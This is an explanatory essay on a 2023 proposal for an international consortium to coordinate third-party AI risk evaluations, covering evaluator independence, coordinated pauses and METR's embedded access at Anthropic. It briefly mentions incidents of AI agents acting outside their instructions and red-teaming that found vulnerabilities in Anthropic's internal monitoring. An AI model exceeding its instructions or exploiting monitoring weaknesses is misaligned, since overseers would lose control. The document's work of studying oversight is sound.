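# The 2023 Proposal for an International Consortium to Coordinate AI Risk Evaluations

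## The paper and the problems it saw in AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI system can do and what risks it poses. Developers and a small number of outside organisations run these tests to look for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or breaking into computers. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Chan, Frazier and colleagues, in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed an international consortium to coordinate this work. It would connect the companies that build the most capable AI systems with the independent organisations that test them, and connect both with governments and their regulators. It would also certify evaluators, assign them work, set standards and organise the response when a test uncovers something dangerous.

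The consortium would leave the testing of AI models to its members. These would include evaluators, and short summaries often mistakenly describe the consortium itself as a body of evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that it "does not plan to conduct inspections itself", and give limited bandwidth and transparency as the reasons. The one exception is a passage about how the consortium might serve a different international scheme, which gives it some inspection duties.

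The authors first posted the paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 22 October 2023, and posted a third version on 6 November. A shorter paper with eleven authors, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), appeared at SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at that year's NeurIPS machine-learning conference. When the first arXiv version appeared, no government had yet opened an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI. The authors could point only to Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, and were unsure what role it would play.

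Ross Gruetzemacher and Siméon Campos had the initial idea, and the Transformative Futures Institute supported the project. The other authors included Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, and José Hernández-Orallo, who has written at length on how to measure machine intelligence. Some worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, or at SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management. They had experience in the field and also a stake in it, because evaluators would compete for the consortium's certificates.

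### Frontier systems and societal-scale risks

Frontier AI systems are among the most capable of their time, so they may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were examples in late 2023. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests AI systems it did not develop. This testing is narrower than a full audit, which may also examine how a company governs itself or how other firms use its model.

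The paper focuses on tests for societal-scale risks, which are risks from AI to large social systems, nations or other large groups. These include both harms that AI already causes and extreme risks, such as an attack that kills thousands of people. They also include structural risks, which arise when AI changes how a society works, for instance by concentrating economic or political power.

The paper contrasts general-purpose AI with self-driving cars. A faulty car can kill its passengers or a pedestrian, but the harm is limited to people near it. A car also has one intended purpose, so engineers can test it against a specification. The authors complain that many developers of general-purpose AI ignore both specification and purpose. The authors settle on the word "evaluation" mainly because frontier developers already use it.

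### Six evaluators and their friends

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list six third-party evaluators in a table and credit only one, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with a strong record of objective and robust research. The others, including ARC Evals (now called METR), had strong ties to the companies whose systems they tested. Such ties might lead an evaluator to neglect awkward subjects, like the power that AI could concentrate in a few hands. The researchers concede in a footnote that the ties are hard to avoid, because evaluating a new kind of risk is a difficult machine-learning problem and the people with the skills for it often know each other.

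The companies' rules on access made this worse. OpenAI ran a programme for outside researchers, but its admission process was opaque. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no such programme, so access depended heavily on personal connections. The paper also called for evaluators from more countries. It cites a study by George Mason University and the Stimson Center that compared 213 AI strategies from 54 countries and found wide variation in the safety measures that governments thought important. A handful of evaluators from similar backgrounds would reflect only part of that range in their tests.

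More evaluators would not be enough, though, because developers could then shop around for the most lenient, which the authors call a race to the bottom. Suppose a government requires every system to pass an evaluation by an accredited body before release, but lets developers choose the body. A pass from a lax evaluator is worth as much to a developer as one from a strict evaluator, and it is easier to get. Developers therefore choose lax evaluators, and some of the worst come to dominate the market.

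The decline then reinforces itself. Evaluators who lose business when they find risks have a reason to search less thoroughly and to interpret ambiguous results favorably. As they report fewer risks, scrutiny seems less necessary, so investment in it falls and evaluators become worse at finding anything. Meanwhile, people get used to the idea that development is going well, which makes it socially harder to report that it is not. The risks that evaluators still report may be minor ones that make them look diligent without slowing anyone down.

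The evidence for this is thin. The paper cites press reports that Facebook suppressed findings about harms from its models, and that Google forced out a researcher over an article on the harms of large language models. In both cases a company pressured its own staff. Neither case involved rival evaluators undercutting one another, and in 2023 frontier AI had no licensing scheme under which they could have done so. The argument rests on plausible incentives, but nobody had yet seen evaluators race in this way.

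Countries could also race to loosen their rules, because a country with loose rules attracts AI companies and keeps much of the profit while the rest of the world shares the risk. Since there was no authoritative standard for evaluations, a government could copy the least demanding standard it found and still claim to have followed an existing practice.

### Duplicated work, and no plan for bad news

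Even honest and independent evaluators can waste effort if nobody divides the work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine a field in which half of the organisations test for deception and none looks at the concentration of power or at long-horizon planning, a system's ability to pursue a goal over many steps. Evaluators have a reason to favour tractable risks, which yield results sooner than speculative ones. Some duplication is useful because the science is young and a second evaluator can check the first one's result, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues object to duplication that nobody planned. They worry, for instance, that OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts who try to make the company's models misbehave, would tie up willing volunteers at a single firm.

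Evaluators also had no central place to share findings. If one of them found a flaw in a test method or a dangerous ability in a model, others learned of it through personal contacts, academic publications or "haphazard search through masses of preprints". Legislators had no impartial authority to consult. The field had no shared definitions or common standard for reporting results, and Anthropic had described reporting and the relationship between evaluator and developer as a significant challenge.

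In 2023, hardly anyone had worked out which actions to take in response to an unexpected ability, or who would coordinate them. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed that developers pause together after a dangerous finding, and ARC Evals had proposed restrictions that a dangerous test result would trigger. The consortium paper broadens these ideas into "coordinated evaluation-based risk response" (CERR), meaning joint action by developers after such a result.

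Lastly, the authors expected demand for evaluations to exceed supply. They noted that GPT-4 was trained on 2020 hardware and that much faster chips had only just reached cloud customers. They expected some organisations to have enough computing power within 18 months to train systems up to a hundred times larger than GPT-4. That figure comes from a podcast with the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, which is weak support for a forecast. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact number, because cheaper computing lets more organisations build dangerous systems, and more capable systems need more rigorous tests.

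Most of these complaints stem from missing connections between developers, evaluators and regulators, and the authors draw the consortium as a hub between the three groups. In an invented example with 5 developers, 10 evaluators and 10 regulators, if each organisation dealt directly with every organisation outside its own group, there would be 200 links (50 between developers and evaluators, 50 between developers and regulators, and 100 between evaluators and regulators). If each dealt only with the hub, there would be 25. This comparison slightly overstates the hub's advantage, because an evaluator would still need access to the developer's model even if the consortium introduced them. The authors also admit that a consortium could make coordination harder by adding a layer of communication.

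### The evaluators in 2025 and 2026

The shortage of evaluators has eased since 2023 but not ended. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that, as of December 2025, specialised non-profits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time on the safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart had substantially less. These figures are approximate and come from public information. Several co-authors work for evaluators and the paper argues for more auditing, so they have some interest in portraying evaluators as scarce. Hernández-Orallo co-authored both this paper and the 2023 proposal.

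Brundage and colleagues write that an outside evaluator also gets little time with a system, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear safety takes months. They think the field could probably grow enough to give every frontier developer a basic audit, but it could not immediately meet the demand if all of them asked for the most thorough kind.

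In December 2025 eight organisations, including RAND and METR, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. This partly provides the forum and reporting rules that the 2023 proposal found lacking. But all eight founders are in the United States or the United Kingdom, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside test of a Chinese system before its release. Evaluators still negotiate a separate confidential contract with each developer for most evaluations, and they do not agree on what counts as a dangerous capability.

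The new evidence on the race to the bottom is indirect. Developers take part voluntarily and have most of the leverage in negotiations, so an evaluator who publishes something unwelcome may fear losing access to the next model. The 2023 paper described this pressure, but it works more through access than through price. Philanthropy and company payments fund the evaluators. The paper imagined that developers would need evaluators' approval to go to market, but no law yet requires this. Brundage and colleagues still take the danger seriously enough to want standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

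Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compiled a larger data set on whether evaluators neglect whole classes of risk. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, they collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. They scored the detail of the reporting from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the result in context) on each of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They also interviewed ten people at model developers.

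Developers' own reports scored an average of 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, whereas the researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of those subjects. The scores also measure how fully a test was described, not the test's quality. The pattern across subjects is more informative. Only about 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and third parties hardly covered it either, because developers hold the information. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, though earlier reports had shown that it was possible. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

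Reuel and colleagues left out the evaluations that METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute had carried out with developers, because those dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. The two surveys therefore describe separate groups, a few hundred specialists who test for dangerous capabilities and a scattered, mostly academic group who measure bias and offensive content. The 2023 proposal put both kinds of harm under one heading and called for one body to divide up the work. Structural risks still have no obvious group to take responsibility for them. Brundage and colleagues deliberately exclude them from the audits they propose, and the study of social impacts covers only properties of the model itself. The 2023 proposal's account of the neglect of risks like the concentration of power is still largely accurate.

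### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest recent change is in outside evaluators' access to AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company on a continuing basis, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. The promise came amid a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders who can publish their conclusions. It adds that evaluators need expertise and must be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company they assess.

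Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what the company removed.

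Before the announcement, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, for reasons close to those in the 2023 proposal. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The October terms weaken only one part of this objection, because a company that cannot veto a report has given up some control. Amodei had compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

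METR's record so far does not look like that of a captured evaluator. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. In May 2026, METR published its review of a section of an Anthropic risk report on catastrophic risk from AI that automates research and development (METR, 2026). It issued an original version and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, and promised a further review if other changes affected its opinions. Evaluators far into the spiral described in the 2023 paper would be unlikely to work this way. However, these are cases that both METR and Anthropic were willing to make public.

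Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief and a co-author of the social-impact study, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

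OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these evaluations included tests of deception, offensive hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI describes this as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods. It treats the results as a supplement to the tests required by its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. One of the outside tests was METR's time-horizon evaluation, which measures how long a task a model can complete.

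Both companies have turned to METR. Its access at Anthropic goes far beyond anything described in the 2023 paper, although METR was already in the paper's table of six evaluators. If METR's headcount was still in the range Brundage and colleagues gave in January, the six people at Anthropic alone made up 12 to 29 per cent of its staff.

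## How the consortium would work

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the consortium three objectives. It would act as an intermediary between evaluators, developers, governments and other interested parties, and coordinate their response to dangerous findings. It would set standards quickly and with little bureaucracy. It would also advise regulators, help them assess risks themselves, and certify evaluators so that regulators know whom to trust. If Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce or a new organisation took over part of this work, the consortium could do the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mainly wanted to link standard-setting to testing, so that what evaluators learn from one model changes how they test the next.

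### Safety levels as a scale of danger

The consortium's procedure depends on responsible scaling policies, an idea that was about a month old when the paper appeared. In such a policy, a developer commits in writing to the safeguards that each level of AI capability requires. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were presumably at ASL-2.

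Under that policy, Anthropic had to test an ASL-2 model for warning signs of ASL-3, and an ASL-3 model for warning signs of ASL-4. It also had to define the warning signs of each level before training models at the level below. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

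### From application to approval

In the 2023 paper's flow chart, a developer that wants to train a larger model than any before it first applies to the consortium, which classes the planned model as frontier or fringe. The classification depends mainly on how much computing power training will use, though other factors can count, and the consortium would update the threshold often. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but the developer knows it before training, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested.

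This model is over the threshold, so the consortium treats it as a frontier system and assigns it to evaluators certified for the hardest work. The consortium divides the tests among them according to their strengths, so one might test whether the model can help with biological weapons and another whether it can help with hacking. The proposal calls for several evaluators on the grounds that a single organisation probably could not yet produce a complete and reliable set of tests.

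During training, the evaluators test the model repeatedly and red-team it, deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. With an ASL-2 model, they look for the warning signs of ASL-3. They also search for abilities nobody has defined, because the authors doubt that anyone can list all the dangerous ones beforehand. After testing, each evaluator writes a report recommending that the consortium approve or reject the model. Governments could make these evaluations a condition of release. The paper has no rule for what happens when evaluators disagree.

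Suppose that halfway through training the red team finds that the model can break into well-defended computer networks without help. The consortium quickly tells the other evaluators and developers, much as security researchers share news of an unpatched software flaw. This starts the developers' joint response, called CERR in the proposal. The consortium also writes a new standard so that evaluators will test later models for the same ability. Regulators could agree to defer to the consortium to avoid a full review of each new standard. The founding members would have to agree on the first standards by consensus, which is slower.

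Smaller models, of a size that was at the frontier one safety level ago, would count as fringe systems. Evaluators would test them as rigorously as frontier systems, but with proven methods, and would not need to red-team them continuously or look for unknown abilities. Companies with large testing platforms could do much of this work. The proposal names Scale AI, a data company that would probably not be certified for frontier systems because it did not research new evaluations. It also expresses hope that AI could eventually automate some fringe testing, if it were trustworthy enough. Each time a new safety level arrived, all systems of the old frontier size would become fringe systems, which would free the best evaluators for the newest models.

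Developers often train a finished frontier model a little further for a special purpose. The proposal leaves open whether the resulting model should count as frontier or fringe.

### Pausing together

The best-developed form of CERR in 2023 was coordinated pausing, which Alaga and Schuett had proposed. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it, developers agree in advance that if an internal or external evaluation finds a dangerous capability, they will pause training, evaluation or deployment of that system and of others that may have the same capability. In the example above, competitors with models of a similar size would also have to stop. Alaga and Schuett discuss four practical versions, all of which need developers to act together.

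A developer that pauses alone falls behind those that continue, and the least careful developers may end up in the lead. CERR is one of the strongest reasons for having a consortium, because a central body knows who is training similar systems and can contact all of them at once. But it is also one of the least developed parts of the plan. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how long a pause should last, who could end it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

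### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic has since abandoned much of the scheme that the proposal built on. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) documents the changes. In October 2024 the company redefined the levels as groups of safeguards, whereas they had previously also described models. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because it had found that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It still uses the level names for the safeguards on its existing models. For more capable models, it no longer prescribes a fixed list of controls and instead says that a developer should make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The consortium could still sort models by computing power, but it would have to write its own list of warning signs.

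The commitment to pause is weaker too. A February 2026 rewrite of the policy separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. A consortium with access to every frontier developer could supply that information. Anthropic also says in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must present a safety argument and whether the argument is adequate.

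Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met one of its own thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. For example, if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by about 81. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day before the announcement, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

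The consortium's evaluators would look for warning signs in one model at a time, so they could easily miss a warning of this kind. METR had wider access, including non-public data on the pace of Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the announcement, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

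At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that called for laws on embedded evaluators and on the speed of AI development. The essay also disclosed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic took these steps on its own, whereas a consortium running a CERR would also have asked whether competitors' systems were as far along and tried to get those developers to pause too.

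### Scarce certificates and fixed prices

The consortium would assign evaluators, so a developer could not pick a lenient one. The proposal would also limit the number of certificates for each type of risk. The first certificates might cover biological risks, hacking and ethical concerns, with others to follow. Evaluators would compete for them by inventing better tests, and expert panels without conflicts of interest would choose the winners. This competition matters most for red teaming, because the risk of losing a certificate to a rival gives evaluators a reason to try their best to find something unexpected. Red teaming is difficult to accredit because an examiner can check that an evaluator followed a procedure, but can hardly check how hard it tried.

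The consortium would also set the price of each frontier evaluation, because evaluators who have to accept the work they receive cannot bargain over the fee with each developer. Fixed prices would let the consortium direct evaluators' effort, for example by setting higher prices for tests of a risk that too few of them cover. However, competitors who fix prices usually break the law, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that American antitrust law also applies to non-profits. They suggest that regulators or developers could mandate the prices, or that the law could make an exception. Regulators would be the safer choice, because developers who agreed on what to pay would be fixing prices as buyers.

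Another suggestion is to hide evaluators' identities from developers, so that an evaluator could reject a model without fear of losing future work. The authors doubt that this is realistic. Evaluators might have to keep their specialities secret, and in such a small field people would probably guess who had done the work. Anonymity would also rule out the close access that METR now has inside Anthropic.

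Limiting the number of certificates conflicts with the proposal's aim of a network of evaluators that can grow when demand rises. If the consortium issued three certificates for biological risk, every frontier model needed two of the certified evaluators, and each evaluator could handle two models at once, only three frontier models could be in training at the same time. A fourth developer would have to wait, or the consortium would have to relax its rules. The proposal acknowledges that certified evaluators could run short. It expects the cost of computing to limit how many organisations can train frontier systems, and suggests bringing in academics when evaluators are overstretched. Academics could add expertise, but the consortium would still have to decide whether they needed certificates. If it issued many more certificates, evaluators would have less reason to compete.

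### A regulatory market with two intermediaries

The certificates would create a version of the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a market would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, but that industry should not make decisions about public values on its own. In their scheme, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators and audits whether they achieve that outcome. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write requirements, monitor compliance and impose penalties.

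Political scientists describe such arrangements as a chain from regulator (R) to intermediary (I) to target (T), in this case from the government to a private regulator to an AI company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add a second intermediary, which makes the chain R–I1–I2–T. The consortium (I1) would set standards and certify the evaluators (I2), who would test the company's model. Governments would still have to do most of the enforcing, because the evaluators would only report and recommend.

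The extra intermediary is needed mainly for CERR, because private regulators who do not coordinate cannot organise a joint pause. The 2023 paper argues that some body has to connect them. Hadfield and Clark, by contrast, see it as an advantage that private regulators could work in many countries without coordinating with one another.

Evaluators in the consortium would compete on the quality of their tests, at a fixed price. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private regulators compete for customers but not on how well they achieve public goals, because the government oversees that. Competing on quality makes some sense for extreme risks, because a government cannot judge an evaluator by counting prevented catastrophes the way it could by counting car accidents. Yet the consortium paper also says the market will reward evaluators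 for offering the lowest cost, which fixed prices would prevent.

A more serious difficulty is who makes the rules. Hadfield and Clark object to leaving detailed standards to international industry bodies because voters cannot hold those bodies to account. The same objection applies to the consortium, which would write standards itself and ask regulators to defer to it for the sake of speed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also draws on Hadfield and Clark, proposes that private bodies develop standards as well as evaluations and audits. It relies on these bodies to discover better ways of governing AI by competing with each other.

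### Members, money and votes

Both developers and evaluators could join, but the proposal leaves open whether they should have equal rights. One option is to give active membership, with a say in decisions and standards, only to organisations without a real or perceived conflict of interest, and passive membership to the rest. This would keep developers from writing the tests for their own models. Applied strictly, the rule would also exclude many evaluators from active membership, because the consortium would decide which of them receive certificates and how much they earn.

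It is also unclear who would pay. Evaluators could charge developers for their work and pay the consortium part of that income as dues or licence fees. The consortium would then benefit financially from high prices and frequent evaluations, and it would control both. Governments could subsidise the consortium instead, but they might threaten to cut its funding when they disliked a decision. Another option in the paper is a mixture of public and private funding.

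The proposal suggests CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as a possible model. Its member states pay according to the size of their economies (GDP), but each has one vote. Larger contributors have sometimes tried to gain more influence, mostly without success. A high-level committee sets broad research objectives and budgets, while a body of researchers and experts has substantial control over daily operations. This model would suit a consortium of states better than one that includes companies and non-profits, because those organizations have no GDP, and basing dues on revenue instead would make the developers the main funders.

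The proposal calls for a consortium that is independent, inclusive, transparent and cooperative across borders, but does not recommend a single best structure for achieving this. The consortium would include experts and officials from the Global South. Outsiders would audit its openness, because security concerns would sometimes force it to keep findings secret. Wide consultation would take time, which could conflict with the aim of setting standards quickly.

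### Precedents from aviation to organic food

Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) the best example of an intermediary because it brings auditors and those they audit into one body. ICAO is a United Nations agency whose own auditors check the aviation systems of member countries, so it supports the idea of a mixed organisation but does not show that a body can succeed while leaving the inspections to others. The paper's example for fast standard-setting is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which connects the teams that respond to cyberattacks. FIRST has to adopt standards quickly because new threats appear so often in computer security.

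One possible model for the consortium is the Geosynthetic Institute, which deals with the fabrics that engineers lay in soil for drainage or stability. Its members include manufacturers, testing laboratories, universities and American government agencies. It accredits laboratories, certifies products and writes specifications through five separate branches. One branch researches gaps in the field, and its findings inform the testing. Under the proposal, the consortium could also have separate branches, and could study problems with evaluation methods that for-profit developers neglect.

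The consortium would have power over approvals similar to that of Quality Assurance International, which certifies organic food for government programmes in several countries. That organisation inspects farms and can grant, refuse or withdraw its label. A country can still let unlabelled food into its market, but it cannot apply the label itself. The consortium, however, would certify evaluators and leave the inspections to them. According to the proposal, the comparison is limited in an important way because a country can keep out falsely labelled organic food that another country accepts, but cannot protect itself in the same way from a dangerous AI system built elsewhere. The consortium would therefore need far more countries to take part and stronger means of enforcement than a label.

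## Rival views on who should run evaluations, and the paper's reception

The consortium would have much power over evaluators but little over developers or states. Rival proposals would put developers, governments, a scientific panel, an international regulator or a loose network of institutes in charge. Their supporters disagree about whether a body can be independent if developers belong to it or pay for it, whether coordination works without the power to compel, and whether a central hub helps evaluators or only adds a layer of administration.

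### Developers, who know their systems best

A developer knows how it trained a model and can test it without sharing secrets outside the company. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for international rules, reports that some developers also claim to be better than outsiders at getting their models to perform. If they are right, an outsider who writes poor prompts could miss a dangerous ability.

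Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute an extreme version of this view to Google DeepMind. They write that the company wants developers to run capability tests with minimal involvement from outsiders, and suggest that it may be trying to escape liability for misuse. Their source, Weidinger and colleagues' *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), is much milder. It divides evaluation into three layers: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. Weidinger and colleagues give developers "primary responsibility" for testing what a system can do, but write that independent auditors' tests of capabilities are necessary too. One reason they give is that developers come to optimise for any test they run often, so some tests are useful only if outsiders keep them secret.

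Gruetzemacher and colleagues also misread a sentence about unreleased models as saying that such models have novel components that outsiders could not deal with. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that testing these models may require new infrastructure, new incentives and standard methods that evaluators and developers can agree on, which is close to what the consortium is meant to provide. The two groups do disagree about the second layer. Weidinger and colleagues think that companies building applications on a model are best placed to test how people use it, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues want third-party evaluators at all three layers.

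Developers have also accepted outside testing in more recent statements. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), written from a developer's point of view, calls independent evaluators crucial but notes that they need early access to models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes three uses for outside assessors: checking the developer's own tests (for instance, by repeating one whose result fell just short of a danger threshold), applying their own methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The Forum says this work complements internal testing but does not replace it, and it leaves developers to choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. Like the 2023 proposal, it calls for accreditation, common methods and steady funding for assessors, but the two differ on who decides whether an outside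 test takes place.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues respond to developers who plead secrecy by pointing out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, some of them hardened against attack and cut off from outside networks. This shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive technology. The comparison does not resolve the argument about knowledge, because a nuclear inspector mostly knows what to look for, while an evaluator searching for unknown abilities may need the developer's help. The IAEA also has its own inspectors and a treaty behind it, and the consortium would have neither. Gruetzemacher and colleagues further weaken the comparison when they argue that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or ships, which are scarce physical objects. METR's recent work inside Anthropic is better evidence that a developer can safely admit outsiders, though METR is there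 only because Anthropic agreed.

### Governments, which can handle secrets

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark urged governments to build their own capacity to measure AI systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite them as preferring government evaluations to third-party ones. Clark also co-wrote the regulatory-market proposal, so he evidently saw room for private regulators.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew on nine auditing regimes to determine how governments and private firms should divide evaluation work. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially grey-box and white-box tests, in which the tester can see some or all of a model's inner workings. Their reasons are the size of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying companies' claims. Private evaluators under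 public oversight could carry out security and governance audits, along with black-box tests, in which the tester uses the model as a customer would.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues apply similar reasoning to who should design the tests. They list nine criteria, including the expertise, secrecy, money and model access that a test requires. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon may need classified information and deep access, so they would have AI safety institutes write it in-house. For a study of whether a model helps people with unclassified biology, they would have governments fund several third parties, and perhaps require developers to produce tests too. They also suggest that public bodies accredit evaluators and negotiate access to models for them, which would give the state much of the consortium's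 work. But they warn that state institutes could become a single point of failure if governments cut their budgets.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues devote one sentence to the case for government testing, in their list of ways the consortium might go wrong. Their best reply is in an earlier passage on independence, where they argue that a body inside a government may have to serve military or commercial aims, and that nationality laws can exclude foreign researchers. Their example is the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to share computing power and data with researchers, which Congress had studied partly to preserve US leadership in AI.

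This is a good argument for setting standards internationally, but a much weaker one for running the most sensitive tests that way, because few governments would show classified weapons research to evaluators picked by an international consortium. However, government testing also needs coordination. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports an argument by Ziosi and colleagues that a state institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so institutes would have to accept one another's results. Somebody would need to ensure the results were comparable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do consider starting with national consortia, which would be easier to set up, have more power to enforce decisions and could later coordinate with one another.

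### A scientific panel or an international regulator

The lightest alternative is an expert commission like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which checks and summarises existing climate research for governments. A commission on AI evaluations could establish what experts agree on and tell policymakers which tests to trust. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argues that involving governments in this way gives scientific conclusions political legitimacy and makes officials more willing to act. It recommends broad reports every few years through the United Nations, and separate yearly assessments of advanced AI led by independent scientists.

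Gruetzemacher and colleagues answer that preventing extreme risks will probably take more than expert advice. They are right about emergencies, since even a yearly report would come too late for developers who need to know immediately that a rival's model can break into computer networks. But the Carnegie plan is meant to inform governments, and a panel could do that alongside a consortium. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also cite the IPCC as a precedent for certifying evaluators, which is odd because the IPCC doesn't certify anyone.

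Supporters of an international regulator start from the consortium's greatest weakness, its inability to make anyone comply. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, so a country that refused to join would lose customers. Ho and colleagues described several possible institutions the same year, including one that would set international standards, help countries meet them and monitor compliance.

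Gruetzemacher and colleagues present the consortium as a partner for such bodies. They say that Trager's organisation would need agreed standards but would not create them, so the consortium could. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes Trager's organisation as developing standards itself, which would leave the consortium less to contribute. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue more convincingly that one specialised body would save each new regulator from running its own evaluations. They go too far when they claim that the consortium would "directly embody" the kind of institution that enforces standards, because they admit elsewhere that it would rely on governments for enforcement.

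The main argument for starting without a regulator is speed. Some researchers in the review think new treaties are infeasible in the near future because the major powers are rivals and ratification is slow. Voluntary coordination can still help developers share information about faulty tests, since everyone who uses a test benefits from learning about its flaws. A joint pause is much harder to arrange voluntarily because a single company that refuses to stop can undermine it.

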